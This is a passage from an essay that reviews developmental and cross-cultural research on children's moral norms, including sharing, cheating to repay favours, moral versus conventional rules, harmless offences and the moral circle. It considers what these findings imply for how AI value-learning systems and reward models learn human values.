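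The timing varied somewhat. In four societies, the generous message had a reliable effect from the age of about six to eight. In Berlin and Phoenix it already had one at four, but children that young did not choose like local adults when they heard the neutral message. House and colleagues suspect that these children may have learned to obey adults without being committed to a norm.

The same project also tested whether children would give up something of their own to punish someone else's choice. *Social norms and cultural diversity in the development of third-party punishment* (2020), by House, Kanngiesser and colleagues, reports the results for 603 children in those six societies. Messages that recommended punishing selfishness generally influenced children more than messages that recommended punishing sharing. Children therefore do not adopt all norms equally readily, perhaps because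 they already know what their community approves of.

Following a stranger's advice for one choice is very different from adopting a norm, so studies of children in their own communities are useful. Major-Smith, Chaudhary and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperation and partner choice among Agta hunter-gatherer children*, gave 179 children in 14 camps in the Philippines five sweets each to keep or give away. The only strong predictor of how much a child gave was how much the adults in the camp gave. Neither the generosity of the child's own parents nor the child's age was a strong predictor. The result for age fits poorly with the idea that children start to match local adults in middle childhood. The link between adults' and children's giving may also have a cause other than learning. For instance, adults and children might both share less if food is scarce or people keep moving away.

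In *The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms*, Lew-Levy, Maurits and colleagues (2026) studied two peoples who live in the same villages in the Republic of the Congo. Among the BaYaka, who are foragers, anyone may demand a share of what somebody else has. The Bandongo, who fish and farm, treat resources as a family's private property and usually barter or sell them to other families. The researchers expected children to learn how to share within their own group before learning how to share with the other group, but the children acquired both sets of norms in middle childhood. Bandongo adults mostly reported learning the norms through instruction, while BaYaka adults mostly reported learning them by watching and copying. Children can apparently learn very different rules, in different ways, at about the same age.

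### Behaviour and norms in five societies

Adults' behaviour is an imperfect guide to their norms because people fall short of their own standards. For example, only about half the adults in Phoenix shared, though considerably more judged sharing to be the more correct choice. Those adults had just made the choice themselves, which may have influenced their judgments. In *The emergence of cooperative behaviors, norms, and strategies across five diverse societies*, Amir, Ahl and colleagues (2026) measured behaviour in 413 children aged 5 to 13 and collected judgments about what was right from 163 of their peers and 86 adults. The participants lived in Canada, Peru, rural Uganda, the urban United States and the Shuar communities of Ecuador.

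The children played four games that measured fairness, trustworthiness, forgiveness and honesty. In the fairness game, which resembled Blake and colleagues' experiment, children accepted or rejected unequal divisions of sweets between themselves and a peer. In the other games, they could return a favour, forgive a mistake or tell the truth, though this often meant giving something up.

Duke University's *How Cultural Norms Shape Childhood Development* reports that younger children in all five societies tended to put their own interests first. In middle childhood, which it puts at about eight to 13, their behaviour moved towards what their own community considered right. In some societies, children became more likely to reject an unfair advantage or to share with an anonymous person. Shuar children instead focused on avoiding waste, which their community also endorsed.

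The Shuar children show why it was worth collecting the norms separately. Rejecting an unequal division throws every sweet away. A researcher who assumed that fairness means equality would record a Shuar child as selfish or slow to develop for accepting the larger share, when she may be doing what people around her think is right. But a greedy child and a child who hates waste would both accept, so the norm makes it more likely that a child who accepts is following it, but doesn't prove this for any particular child.

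Children converged on adult norms most clearly for fairness and trustworthiness. With honesty, they often knew what was right before they consistently did it. Children and adults in all five societies strongly agreed that people should forgive accidents. Katherine McAuliffe, whose laboratory ran the study, says in Boston College's *The emergence of cooperation* that this was the most surprising result, because her team's earlier work had found that punishment was common across societies. She suggests that researchers may have overestimated how much people want to punish because they gave participants no chance to forgive. Cushman and colleagues, for instance, asked the children in Boston only about naughtiness and punishment. If McAuliffe is right, children seem harsher in some studies than they are because of how researchers questioned them.

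Forgiving accidents is a promising candidate for an anchor, but it is a narrow judgment, because people can forgive an act they still consider wrong. The five societies also did not include Yasawa or the Himba, among whom intention had no significant overall effect on adults' judgments in the ten-society study.

Amir and colleagues also identified three strategies that children followed across the games. Some took whatever gave them the most, some cooperated with people in general, and some cooperated depending on their partner. The mix changed with age and differed between societies. Children in more industrialised societies were more likely to cooperate with strangers, whom they probably meet more often. A child who gives nothing to an anonymous stranger in a game may therefore be generous to her cousins, and an AI system that learned only from the game would misjudge her.

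The 86 adults average only 17 per community, so the percentage for any one community's norm could easily be off by 20 points. McAuliffe also helped lead the seven-country and six-country experiments, so the three studies are not fully independent. The results show that children come to resemble the people around them, but they don't show which of those people children learn from. McAuliffe's team is now comparing the influence of adults and peers in four of the five countries.

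### Why children break rules they endorse

Two experiments from 2025 show that children who know honesty is right sometimes cheat to help other people, not only to win prizes for themselves. Tietz, Warneken and Grueneisen (2025), in *Children Cheat to Return a Favor*, told 48 children aged five to eight in Leipzig about a child who could win a sticker for another player by peeking behind a barrier. On a scale from 1 (very good) to 5 (very bad), the children rated peeking 4.5 on average and following the rules 1.2. They condemned peeking just as strongly if the other player had earlier shared her own stickers. Only five of the 48 ever advised the character to peek.

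The researchers then put another 184 children in the same position. Each child played alongside a research assistant, who won stickers that the child especially liked. She gave one to some of the children and none to the others. Later, each child was alone in the room and could cheat by peeking to win a sticker for her, with nothing further to gain in that round. Children who had received a sticker were more likely to cheat for her in all three rounds. Cheating was most common in the last round, even though the experimenter had announced it was the last, so the children were probably repaying a favour rather than hoping for another. In a dice game afterwards, the favour no longer made a clear difference, perhaps because the children considered the debt settled.

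Abuova, Tietz and Grueneisen (2025), in *Collaborative Dishonesty*, tested 192 children aged six to eight in Kazakhstan. In each of five rounds, a child rolled five dice behind a barrier and told the experimenter how many had landed on a star. Each star earned two stickers. Some children kept both, while others split them equally with a partner. Honest reports would have averaged 0.83 stars a round, but the children's reports averaged 1.54. If few of them miscounted, they falsely reported a star for about one in six of the dice that hadn't landed on one.

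The children exaggerated more when the partner benefited too, even though each false star then earned them only half as much, so greed cannot explain the increase. Children in Kazakh-speaking classes also reported more stars than children in Russian-speaking classes at the same schools, who followed the same curriculum. Parents from the Kazakh-speaking classes scored higher on both collectivism and individualism, so the difference cannot simply be attributed to a more collectivist culture.

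Researchers have found a similar gap between judgment and behaviour when children share. House and colleagues describe a study in Boston in which three- and four-year-olds thought they should give away about 43% of their stickers but gave only 13%. By seven or eight, children gave as much as they said they should. Younger children seem to know this norm before they are willing to give up the stickers it requires.

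Cheating to return a favour tended to become more common with age, while children's condemnation of it stayed about the same. Reluctance to give up something of their own does not explain this cheating. When a child owes a favour, the norm against cheating conflicts with the norm of returning help. In Leipzig, about 85% of the children thought that somebody who had received help should be the one to help in return. Hearing a story about owing a favour may not create the same sense of obligation as owing one. Tietz and colleagues also acknowledge that children who judged the story may have wanted an adult to think well of them, whereas the children who peeked believed they were alone. Because different children took part in the two studies, the results cannot show that any particular child cheated after condemning cheating.

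An AI system would learn different things from the children's judgments and their behaviour. If it learned from the ratings, it would conclude that cheating is wrong even to repay a kindness. If it used inverse reinforcement learning on the games, it might conclude that repaying a kindness often matters more than honesty. Researchers could choose between these readings by asking the children who cheated whether they had done something wrong. Those who said yes would still hold the norm but have given in to pressure, while those who said no would be making an exception for favours that the story did not reveal.

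### A stable way of learning is not a stable norm

A child in Phoenix and a Shuar child may respond to norms in much the same way and still grow up to disagree about whether to share with a stranger, because they have a common capacity to learn norms but learn different ones. Stability in that capacity and stability in the norms themselves could both be useful in value learning, but for different purposes.

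A stable norm could be an anchor because it supplies content. The best candidates from this research are the norms that nobody should take everything when others could have a share and that people should forgive accidents. Equal division, reward for merit and refusing an advantage all vary too much with age or society to anchor a chatbot with users everywhere.

A stable capacity to learn norms doesn't determine which norms people learn, but it does suggest what information an AI system needs. If people everywhere learn to follow the rules of their own community, the system needs a record of which community each judgment came from. Suppose 80% of people in one town think it right to share with a stranger, and 20% in another town do. A reward model trained on equal numbers of comparisons from both towns, without that record, would fit a 50–50 split and give the two choices equal scores, just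 as it would if people had no preference. With the towns recorded, it could learn to score sharing about 1.4 higher than not sharing in the first town and about 1.4 lower in the second.

The same capacity could lead a system to learn bad norms. Children shared more after an adult called sharing right, but they shared less after an adult called it wrong. The message against sharing had a somewhat smaller effect, but the difference could be due to chance. In some societies, so few children shared anyway that the message could hardly reduce the number. Children were also more willing to punish selfishness than sharing, which is a better sign that they resist some norms, though they may have been relying on norms they had already learned. Developers who wanted a system to reject a cruel local norm would have to give it another reason to do so, such as a judgment about harm that does not depend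 on what the community permits.

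## Moral rules, social conventions and harmless offences

A judgment about harm can restrain a cruel local norm only if people keep it when their community permits the cruelty. Psychologists have a standard way to check this. They distinguish moral rules, which people treat as binding whatever anyone in charge says, from social conventions, such as dress codes, which people treat as binding only where a group has adopted them. Elliot Turiel, a student of Kohlberg's, devised the tests in the 1970s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, he borrowed from philosophers who had tried to define morality. Suppose that one boy hits a classmate and another comes to school in his pyjamas. If a child says that both boys did wrong, a researcher asks four more questions, and Turiel's theory predicts these answers:

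| Question | Hitting a classmate | Wearing pyjamas to school |
|---|---|---|
| Would it be wrong if the teacher allowed it? | Yes | No |
| Would it be wrong at a school in another country? | Yes | Not if that school has no rule against it |
| How bad is it? | Very bad | A little bad |
| Why is it wrong? | It hurts him | There is a rule, or nobody else does it |

Turiel and his followers rely mainly on the first two questions. Seriousness is a weaker guide, since a child may think it worse to wear pyjamas to school for a week than to steal one grape. Elizabeth Fitton and Ann Dowker reported at a 2002 conference that when they matched the two kinds of offence for seriousness, children no longer distinguished between them on the other tests. The tests also don't show whether a judgment is correct. A child who thinks writing with the left hand is wrong in every country, even if teachers allow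 it, is making a mistaken moral judgment.

### What children distinguish, and from what age

Piaget and Kohlberg thought that young children could not distinguish moral rules from social conventions. On Kohlberg's account, children between about two and a half and six call an act wrong because adults punish it. From the mid-1970s, Turiel, Judith Smetana, Larry Nucci and others tested this with short stories about familiar misdeeds, such as hitting, stealing, chewing gum in class or calling a teacher by her first name. By age four, and often earlier, most children answered differently about the two kinds of misdeed, in the way Turiel predicted. Rottman and Young, in *Mechanisms of Moral Development*, cite work by Smetana in which children began to make the distinction at about three. *The codevelopment of moral and conventional normative stances* followed children from age two and a half to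 three and a half and found that their views on the two kinds of rule developed along distinct paths.

Turiel thinks children learn to distinguish moral rules from conventions by what they see. If a boy pushes a girl off a swing, a child watching can see that she is in pain, remember what pain is like, and compare this with what would have happened if he had left her alone. If a boy breaks a convention by wearing pyjamas to school, the child sees no one get hurt. Nucci and Turiel reported in 1978 that when preschoolers broke conventions, mostly adults reacted, and they talked about rules and order.

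Experiments with unfamiliar acts fit Turiel's account. Smetana told preschoolers about invented actions. They thought an action wrong if a picture showed it making someone cry, but usually not if it was merely forbidden. Philip Zelazo and colleagues described strange animals that felt pain when petted or pleasure when hit, and young children condemned the petting and accepted the hitting. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, "it would be better if she were not hurt" does not imply "people ought not to push". Turiel does not explain how the child gets from the first to the second.

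Children don't always think an authority can change even the standard examples of social conventions. Tisak and Turiel found in 1988 that children in their first two years of school thought it wrong to wear pyjamas there whatever an authority said. Nobes and Pawson, in *Children's understanding of social rules and social status*, also questioned 129 children aged four to nine, who thought that conventions invented by adults were harder to change than those invented by children.

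### The widow who ate fish

Haidt (1992) notes in *Moral Judgment, Affect, and Culture* that other researchers found at least some grasp of conventions among children in Nigeria, Korea and the Virgin Islands. But most such studies used acts that Western researchers considered plainly harmful or plainly harmless. In 1987, Shweder, Mahapatra and Miller used a wider range of acts to compare Brahmin and low-caste adults and children living around a medieval Hindu temple in Bhubaneswar, India, with adults and children from a middle-class neighbourhood in Chicago.

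Both groups thought it morally wrong for a man to kick a sleeping dog. The Indian participants also thought it a serious moral wrong for an eldest son to have a haircut and eat chicken the day after his father died, and for a widow to eat fish two or three times a week. The Americans saw nothing wrong with either. Shweder and colleagues concluded that people in Bhubaneswar made little or no use of the idea of a convention.

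Turiel, Melanie Killen and Charles Helwig replied that the two groups might share a moral principle but disagree about the facts. People in Bhubaneswar believed that the son's meal would deny salvation to his father's soul. They also believed that fish arouses sexual desire, so a widow who ate it might have sex and offend her husband's spirit, causing great suffering. An American who believed the same things might also condemn the widow.

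Whether the reply is right affects how much the judgment would change with better information. If people condemn the widow because of what they think fish will make her do, they should stop once they no longer believe it. If they think a widow owes it to her husband not to eat fish, whatever the consequences, learning more about fish would not change their judgment. We could not tell from their verdict alone which reason they had.

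### Harmless offences in Brazil and Philadelphia

To separate these explanations, researchers needed acts that people found offensive but agreed had harmed nobody. Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993), in *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?*, wrote five stories:

- A woman cuts up her old national flag and cleans the bathroom with the pieces.
- A son promises his dying mother that he will visit her grave every week, then is too busy to go.
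- A family eats its dog after a car has killed it.
- A brother and sister kiss passionately in secret.
- A man has sex with a dead chicken from the supermarket, then cooks and eats it.

They interviewed 360 people in Philadelphia and two Brazilian cities, wealthy Porto Alegre in the south and poorer Recife in the northeast. In each city they interviewed 60 children aged 10 to 12 and 60 adults aged 19 to 26, with half of each age group from higher social status and half from lower. Only adults heard the story about the chicken. Philadelphia's Board of Education would not allow the story about the siblings in its public schools, so lower-status children there instead heard about a boy who makes himself vomit to eat more sweets. Everyone also heard standard stories, including one about a girl who pushes a boy off a swing and hurts him.

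The interviewers asked whether each act was wrong and why, whether it hurt anyone, whether seeing it would bother the participant, and whether someone should stop or punish the person who did it. They also described one country where people often did this and another where they never did, and asked whether both customs were OK. Participants who called one of the customs bad were treating the act as wrong everywhere, not just against local custom. The table shows the average share of the offensive acts that each group judged wrong everywhere. The "harmless" columns include only answers from people who said the act hurt nobody but would bother them.

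| City and status | Children, all answers | Children, harmless | Adults, all answers | Adults, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recife, lower | 93% | 100% | 70% | 76% |
| Recife, higher | 82% | 85% | 26% | 33% |
| Porto Alegre, lower | 86% | 89% | 64% | 79% |
| Porto Alegre, higher | 58% | 72% | 29% | 28% |
| Philadelphia, lower | 72% | 79% | 63% | 60% |
| Philadelphia, higher | 25% | 35% | 14% | 10% |

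Children were stricter than adults. Excluding the chicken story, they judged 69% of the acts wrong everywhere, compared with 39% for adults, although they were no more likely to see a victim. In a pilot, many children had said that even eating with one's hands was wrong everywhere, perhaps to show how good they were. The researchers therefore began each child's interview by explaining that some customs can differ between countries, which should have made the children more lenient and narrowed the measured gap. If some children still exaggerated to impress the interviewer, that would have widened it.

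Piaget's theory offers a developmental explanation. As Haidt describes it, children regard rules as sacred and unchangeable until about 12 or 13, when they realise that people make rules and can agree to change them. The theory could also explain why the higher-status children in Philadelphia were far more permissive than the other children of the same age, because Piaget thought authoritarian parenting delayed this shift, and lower-status parents tended to be more authoritarian. However, the higher-status adults in Recife were all university students, so university, or the kind of person who goes there, could also explain why they were more permissive than the children.

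Children's answers differed greatly by city, and were strictest in Recife and most permissive in Philadelphia. Adults' answers differed reliably by city only after the researchers excluded those that mentioned harm or said the act would not bother the participant. Status mattered more than city. Students at the University of Pennsylvania answered more like Brazilian students than like people interviewed outside a McDonald's in a poor area near their campus. The Pennsylvania students appealed to harm, rights or freedom in 59% of their explanations, compared with 16% for the lower-status adults. Haidt and colleagues concluded that studies comparing students in different countries could exaggerate how much cultures agree. Using graduates as AI annotators could exaggerate agreement in the same way.

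The higher-status adults were all students, but the children's answers are evidence that years of schooling don't explain the difference between status groups. The children were all 10 to 12, so they had probably spent similar numbers of years in school, yet in Philadelphia the lower-status children judged 72% of the acts wrong everywhere and the higher-status children 25%. The higher-status children attended private schools and the others public ones, but the Philadelphia groups also differed in race and religion. All the higher-status participants there were White and all the lower-status ones were Black. Most of the lower-status participants were Baptist, while two thirds of the higher-status children were Jewish. In Porto Alegre everybody was White and nearly everybody Catholic, and status still made a difference, so race and religion cannot be the whole explanation.

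Comparing the lower-status adults is less conclusive. They averaged 11.5 years of schooling in Philadelphia and 7.8 in Porto Alegre, but judged almost the same share of acts to be wrong everywhere. In the "harmless" column, though, the Philadelphians were more permissive. The researchers used status to identify two communities within each city and did not try to determine which difference between those communities mattered.

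### Hidden harm and other explanations

Turiel's reply to Shweder could apply here too if the stricter participants saw harm that the researchers had missed, and some did. Over a third of adults thought that the man who ate the chicken was harming himself, usually because he might get ill. But adults named a victim other than the person responsible in only 13% of cases, and the differences between status groups persisted when the researchers excluded every answer that mentioned harm. Excluding these answers left about a quarter of the adults with no answers to analyse. Among the rest, lower-status adults judged that 60% to 79% of the acts they said hurt nobody were wrong everywhere.

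Being harder to shock does not fully explain why some groups were permissive. Adults in Philadelphia were more likely than Brazilians to say that the acts would bother them, and students there said so about 65% of the time. They apparently did not regard their own disgust as a reason to condemn anyone. In the seven groups that usually condemned the acts, people's judgments of whether an act was wrong everywhere matched whether it bothered them 70% of the time, and whether they saw harm in it only 56% of the time. In the four mostly permissive groups, these judgments matched harm more often (66%) than being bothered (55%).

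People may also condemn an act first and look for harm afterwards. One child struggled to explain what was wrong with cleaning a bathroom with a flag and eventually suggested that it might clog the drain. If this is common, the beliefs about widows and fish in Bhubaneswar may partly be a justification for a rule that people would have kept anyway. A list of the harms people mention cannot show whether they believed in the harm before they condemned the act.

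The reply that people see hidden harm in seemingly harmless offences works better for a different case. Shaun Nichols reported in 2002 that Americans thought it wrong for a dinner-party guest to spit in their own water glass before drinking from it, even if the host allowed it. He attributed this to disgust, without asking participants whether anyone was harmed. When Edward Royzman and colleagues repeated the experiment and asked, 71% of participants said that the spitting affected the other guests badly, and those participants were more likely than the rest to condemn it despite the host's permission.

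The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a more technical objection to the study in Brazil and Philadelphia. People can want to punish a breach of convention, so asking about punishment does not identify a moral judgment. The interviewers also never asked whether the act would still be wrong if an authority allowed it. Studies by Renatas Berniūnas and colleagues in 2016 and 2020 used tests closer to Turiel's and also asked about harm. Their stories included eating a pet dog and defecating in a Buddhist temple. Participants often gave answers typical of moral judgments even when they considered the act harmless. These results are better evidence than the earlier study that morality extends beyond harm for some people.

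Royzman, Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin suggested in 2014 that some people just find the hypothetical questions hard. To judge an act in a society where everybody has agreed to allow it, people have to set aside the society they know. Participants who did worse on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to say that wearing pyjamas to work would still be wrong in such a society. The researchers speculated that this could explain the effect of status in the earlier study, which would make that effect partly a measurement artefact. However, they did not compare people of different status.

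Some of the disagreement is about what the word "moral" means. In 1991, Turiel and two colleagues found that many American high school and college students thought incest was wrong in every country, whatever the law said, but explained this by appealing to nature, religion or custom instead of harm. These judgments pass Turiel's main tests for a moral judgment, but he and his colleagues reserved the word "moral" for judgments like those about hitting. If researchers count only judgments about harm, rights or justice as moral, the claim that morality is about those things becomes true by definition, and we learn nothing from it about what people condemn.

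### When authority excuses harm

An act that clearly hurts somebody can also meet some of the criteria for a moral offence but not others. Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007), in *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, pointed out that researchers had tested harm almost entirely with playground offences, even when their participants were convicted murderers. They tested a wider range of stories online with 1,635 adults, each of whom judged two versions of one story. In one story, a teacher spanked a disruptive pupil. The law and her principal prohibited spanking in one version and allowed it in the other.

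| Act | Share who said it was OK when not prohibited | Share who said it was OK when prohibited |
|---|---|---|
| Physically abusing military trainees in a mock interrogation | 58% | 9% |
| Hitting | 52% | 14% |
| Spanking a pupil | 44% | 5% |
| Whipping | 22% | 6% |
| Abusing prisoners | 15% | 1% |
| Pulling hair | 14% | 4% |

Permission made each of these acts more acceptable to participants. They were also more likely to accept an officer whipping a drunken sailor if it happened 300 years ago than if it happened in 2004. Many people therefore treat some rules against harm as dependent on authority, time or place.

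Even with permission, 86% of people rejected hair-pulling and 85% rejected the abuse of prisoners, so the effect of permission does not show that they regard harm as a matter of convention. Permission made more difference to judgments of the mock interrogation, which was meant to prepare soldiers for capture. Rottman and Young cite later research in which people's judgments of harmful acts depended more on rules if the acts might also do some good. A ban also gives people a second reason to object, because a teacher who spanks a child in spite of it is breaking the law too.

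*Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* (Fessler, Barrett and Kanovsky, 2015) found a similar pattern outside the United States. People judged harmful acts less bad if the acts had happened long ago or far away, or if an authority approved of them. *When injustice is at stake, moral judgements are not parochial* (Piazza and Sousa, 2016) objected that distance and approval do not weaken judgments this way when people think an act is unjust. *Moral parochialism misunderstood* (Fessler, Holbrook and colleagues, 2016) replied that the 2015 study had tested whether a judgment has to apply everywhere to count as moral. Someone who judges a distant beating less harshly than a local one may still think both are wrong.

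### Condemning harm and limiting morality to harm

Condemnation of direct harm to an innocent person is fairly stable across ages and cultures. Children condemn it by about four, and people in both Bhubaneswar and Chicago condemned kicking the dog. In each of the 12 groups in Brazil and Philadelphia, at least 77% wanted someone to stop or punish the girl who pushed the boy off the swing. Fewer agreed that such pushing is wrong everywhere. All the lower-status children in Recife thought so, but only half the students there did, perhaps because they were reluctant to call another country's custom bad. An anchor should therefore be worded as "it is wrong to hurt an innocent person for one's own convenience", without the assumption that everyone thinks this applies in every society.

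Limiting morality to harm has neither kind of stability. Only four of the 12 groups were mostly permissive about the offensive acts: the three groups of students and the higher-status children in Philadelphia. A reward model trained on similar people's judgments could learn that an act with no victim is never wrong, as though this minority view were widely shared. Developers may still have good reasons to build a chatbot that doesn't interfere in people's harmless private lives. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that the law should not forbid acts simply because others consider them sinful. His argument is about liberty and doesn't require everyone to agree that the acts are innocent.

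Even children's condemnation of direct harm may depend on who is hurt. Rottman and Young describe a study by Marjorie Rhodes and Lisa Chalik in which children aged three to nine did not think it intrinsically wrong to hurt the feelings of someone from another group.

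## Who counts morally: strangers, distant people, animals and robots

Two people can agree that it is wrong to hurt the innocent and still disagree about who the rule protects. A child who thinks people owe consideration only to their own group may still understand hurt feelings perfectly well. A person's moral circle is the set of beings they think are owed moral concern. Psychologists often picture it as a series of rings, with family and friends in the middle, strangers further out and animals near the edge.

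Many philosophers and psychologists believe that the circle of moral concern widens. The philosopher Peter Singer has argued that human concern spread over history from family and tribe to nation and race, and that reasoning drove the change. Kohlberg thought that concern widens similarly as each person grows up, because adolescents can work out that all human beings have value, whatever the local conventions. If so, young children should care mostly about the people closest to them. Marshall, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *When development constricts our moral circle*, argue that in several respects young children start with a wider circle than adults have.

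They define moral concern as a sense that people are obliged to help or protect someone, and their argument depends on this definition. They set aside children's behaviour because children, like adults, often fall short of their own judgments, and because the findings on it conflict. Most of their evidence compares children aged five to seven with children aged eight to ten and with adults.

### Parents, friends and strangers

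*How development and culture shape intuitions about prosocial obligations* (Marshall, Gollwitzer and colleagues, 2022) presents the widest-ranging evidence, from 1,140 children and adults in Germany, India, Japan, Uganda and the United States. Participants said whether a parent, friend or stranger in a story was obliged to help a nearby child who had fallen over or was hungry.

Younger children in all five countries generally said that the bystander had to help, whoever the bystander was. In Germany and the United States, older children thought that only parents had to help. In India and Japan, older children mostly still thought that friends and strangers had to help too. In Uganda, older children were even more likely than younger children to think so.

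Marshall and colleagues conclude that no children start with a narrow view of this duty and then widen it. This fairly describes where children start, since young Ugandans already tended to include strangers. But views in Uganda still widened with age, which is hard to reconcile with a general rule that people's views narrow as they grow up. The results fit better with the idea that children start with similar views and then move towards those of the adults around them, as they do with sharing.

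Marshall and Gollwitzer suspect the relevant difference between the countries is collectivism, the degree to which a society puts the group before the individual. They admit this explanation is awkward, because collectivism usually stresses duties to one's own group, not to strangers. But the strangers in the stories had the same ethnicity as the child in need and presumably lived in the same community, so participants in Japan or Uganda may have counted them as part of the group. The samples also differed in wealth, Westernisation and whether people lived in cities or the countryside, and the researchers could not separate these influences.

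A simpler explanation for the young children's answers is that five-year-olds like saying yes to adults, but there is some evidence against this. Young children say no when asked whether a stranger has to help someone if the stranger doesn't know that the person needs help. Researchers also asked American children who was nicer, someone who helped a friend or someone who helped a stranger. Older children chose the person who helped the stranger, perhaps because they expect people to help their friends. Younger children did not think either was nicer. A habit of saying yes could not produce that answer, although guessing could.

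### Strangers who live far away

Marshall and Wilks (2024), in *Does Distance Matter*, asked whether distance weakens the duty to help. They showed about 200 American children aged five to nine and about 200 American adults pairs of people who did not know each other. Some pairs lived within walking distance of each other, and others would have needed an aeroplane to meet. The researchers explained that people can help from far away, for example by giving money, and then asked whether one person would "have to" help if the other needed it. The table combines the two studies and gives their estimates of how likely each age group was to say yes.

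| Age group | Strangers who live close together | Strangers who live far apart |
|---|---|---|
| Younger children (five to about seven and a half) | 64% | 50% |
| Older children (up to nine) | 29% | 6% |
| Adults | 8% | 2% |

Marshall and Wilks emphasise that distance matters less to younger children than to older children or adults. The difference from older children is clear, but the comparison with adults depends on whether the effect is measured in percentage points or odds. Distance lowers younger children's rate of saying yes by 14 percentage points and adults' by only six, because the adults' rate has hardly any room to fall. The researchers compared odds, which distance reduces by a little under half for younger children and by about three quarters for adults.

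The rows differ much more than the columns do. Nearly two thirds of younger children thought that a stranger had to help someone who lived nearby, but hardly any adults did. The largest change with age here is in the belief that strangers have to help anybody.

The children's explanations in the second study support this reading. Among those who said the stranger had to help, the most common reason was that the other person was upset, hurt or in need (about 30% of the explanations the researchers could classify). Among those who said no, almost half gave the general reason that nobody has to help. One child said that people have a right to do as they like and are "free to say no". Younger children more often cited the other person's distress or need, while older children more often said that nobody has to help.

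An adult who says that a stranger doesn't have to help may still care about the person in need. Many adults regard helping strangers as supererogatory, or good but not morally required, so they would praise someone who helps without blaming someone who doesn't. These adults have a narrower moral circle than a six-year-old if moral concern means believing in a duty to help, but their answers do not show a narrower circle if it means thinking that a stranger's suffering is bad and that relieving it is good. A value-learning system would need to distinguish "you must help" from "it would be good to help", because they call for different advice to a user who is deciding whether to give money to a charity abroad.

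Young children's concern also has limits. They may disregard the physical distance between two people but still take account of which groups they belong to. In their first study, Marshall and Wilks described some pairs as liking the same food, music and games and others as liking different ones, which made no reliable difference to children of any age. In the second study, they also divided the characters into two invented groups, the Prembalts and the Strizzers, with different coloured shirts. Younger children more often said that a stranger had to help a member of the same group (67%) than a member of the other group (43%). Marshall and Wilks found no clear age trend in this preference.

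### One person or a hundred dogs

Children and adults differ most strikingly when they have to choose between people and animals. *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do* (Wilks et al., 2021) analysed answers from 554 of the 622 Americans recruited, 268 of them children aged five to nine and 286 adults. Participants imagined two sinking boats and could save only one. One boat carried one to 100 people, and the other carried one to 100 dogs or pigs. Participants could also say that they couldn't decide. The table shows their answers in the larger of the two studies when each boat had one passenger.

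| Choice | Children | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| Save the person, not the dog | 35% | 85% |
| Save the dog, not the person | 28% | 8% |
| Can't decide | 37% | 7% |
| Save the person, not the pig | 57% | 93% |
| Save the pig, not the person | 18% | 3% |
| Can't decide | 25% | 4% |

When one boat held a person and the other held 100 dogs, 71% of children saved the dogs, while 61% of adults still saved the person. The article's summary overstates this adult majority as "almost all".

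Wilks and colleagues checked several other explanations. Some children might have just chosen the bigger number, so the researchers also asked about saving one person or ten plates. Excluding the children who chose the plates made little difference to the results, and the gap between children and adults was also large when each boat held one passenger. Children might also have been reporting whom they liked rather than what was right, so the second study asked participants what "Mr. X", a man who always does the right thing, would do. Children again favoured people much less than adults did, although slightly more than children in the first study had.

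Children and adults gave similar ratings of how clever people, dogs and pigs are and how much they can feel, but they drew different conclusions about whom to save.

Experience with dogs seems to matter. In the first study, children who regularly spent time with a dog leaned towards saving dogs, while the other children leaned towards saving people. The second study found a difference in the same direction, but its sample was too small to be sure. Age made no detectable difference between five and nine, so if the change comes with age, most of it must come after nine. Some of it could also be generational, because older adults favoured people over dogs more than younger adults did, and Wilks and colleagues point out that the younger adults grew up after the animal rights movement of the 1970s.

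Researchers in Poland repeated the comparison with Lego figures and a runaway train. They tested 170 children aged six to nine, all of whom attended Catholic religion classes at school, and 178 adults. About 58% of the children saved one person over one dog, compared with 83% of the adults. With a chimpanzee in place of the dog, the figures were 72% and 89%. The Polish children favoured people more clearly than the American children had.

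The same Polish participants also decided who should get a snack, and most children and most adults gave it to the dog. Presumably few of the adults thought the dog mattered more than the person. They may have thought that a person can find her own food, or they may just have enjoyed feeding dogs. If a system used choices about feeding to learn how much people value animals, it would reach a very different conclusion than if it used choices about rescue.

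### How much is a dog worth?

If we assume that lives simply add up, we can use these choices to estimate how much children and adults value a dog relative to a person. *Becoming Speciesist* (Caviola, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) reports that most children in the American study saved ten dogs over one person. Such a child would value each dog at more than a tenth of a person. An adult who saves one person over 100 dogs would value each dog at less than a hundredth of a person. The typical child would then value a dog more than ten times as much as the typical adult does. Many children saved just two dogs over one person, so they would value a dog at more than half a person, or more than fifty times as much as the typical adult does.

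The weak step is the assumption that lives add up, so that 100 dogs count 100 times as much as one. When there were 100 dogs instead of one, the share of adults who saved the person fell only from 85% to 61%. Some of those adults might have saved the person over any number of dogs, in which case no exchange rate describes their values. Children were far more likely to save the dogs when there were 100 than when there was one, so they seem to care about numbers, but they may not add lives up consistently either.

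A reward model trained on one-to-one choices would have a related problem. If developers dropped the people who couldn't decide, 56% of the remaining children and 91% of the remaining adults would favour the person over the dog. In the Bradley-Terry formula, those shares correspond to score gaps of about 0.2 and 2.4. Over a third of the children couldn't decide and the rest were almost evenly divided, but their small score gap would look like mild agreement that the person matters more.

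Adults in many countries share the preference for people over animals. In the Moral Machine experiment, which Edmond Awad and colleagues published in 2018, people from 233 countries and territories decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Wilks and colleagues report that the two strongest preferences worldwide were for sparing humans over animals and for saving more lives over fewer. Among adults, the preference for humans is stable across cultures, but it is not stable across ages, which no number of answers from adults could have shown. By the usual standards of value learning, such a strong and widespread preference would look like an excellent one for an AI to rely on.

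### Species or intelligence

Adults might favour people over dogs because people are human or because they are more intelligent. A child who favours people less could differ from adults on either point. Singer and other philosophers use the term speciesism for giving a being more moral weight merely because of its species, and they compare it with racism and sexism.

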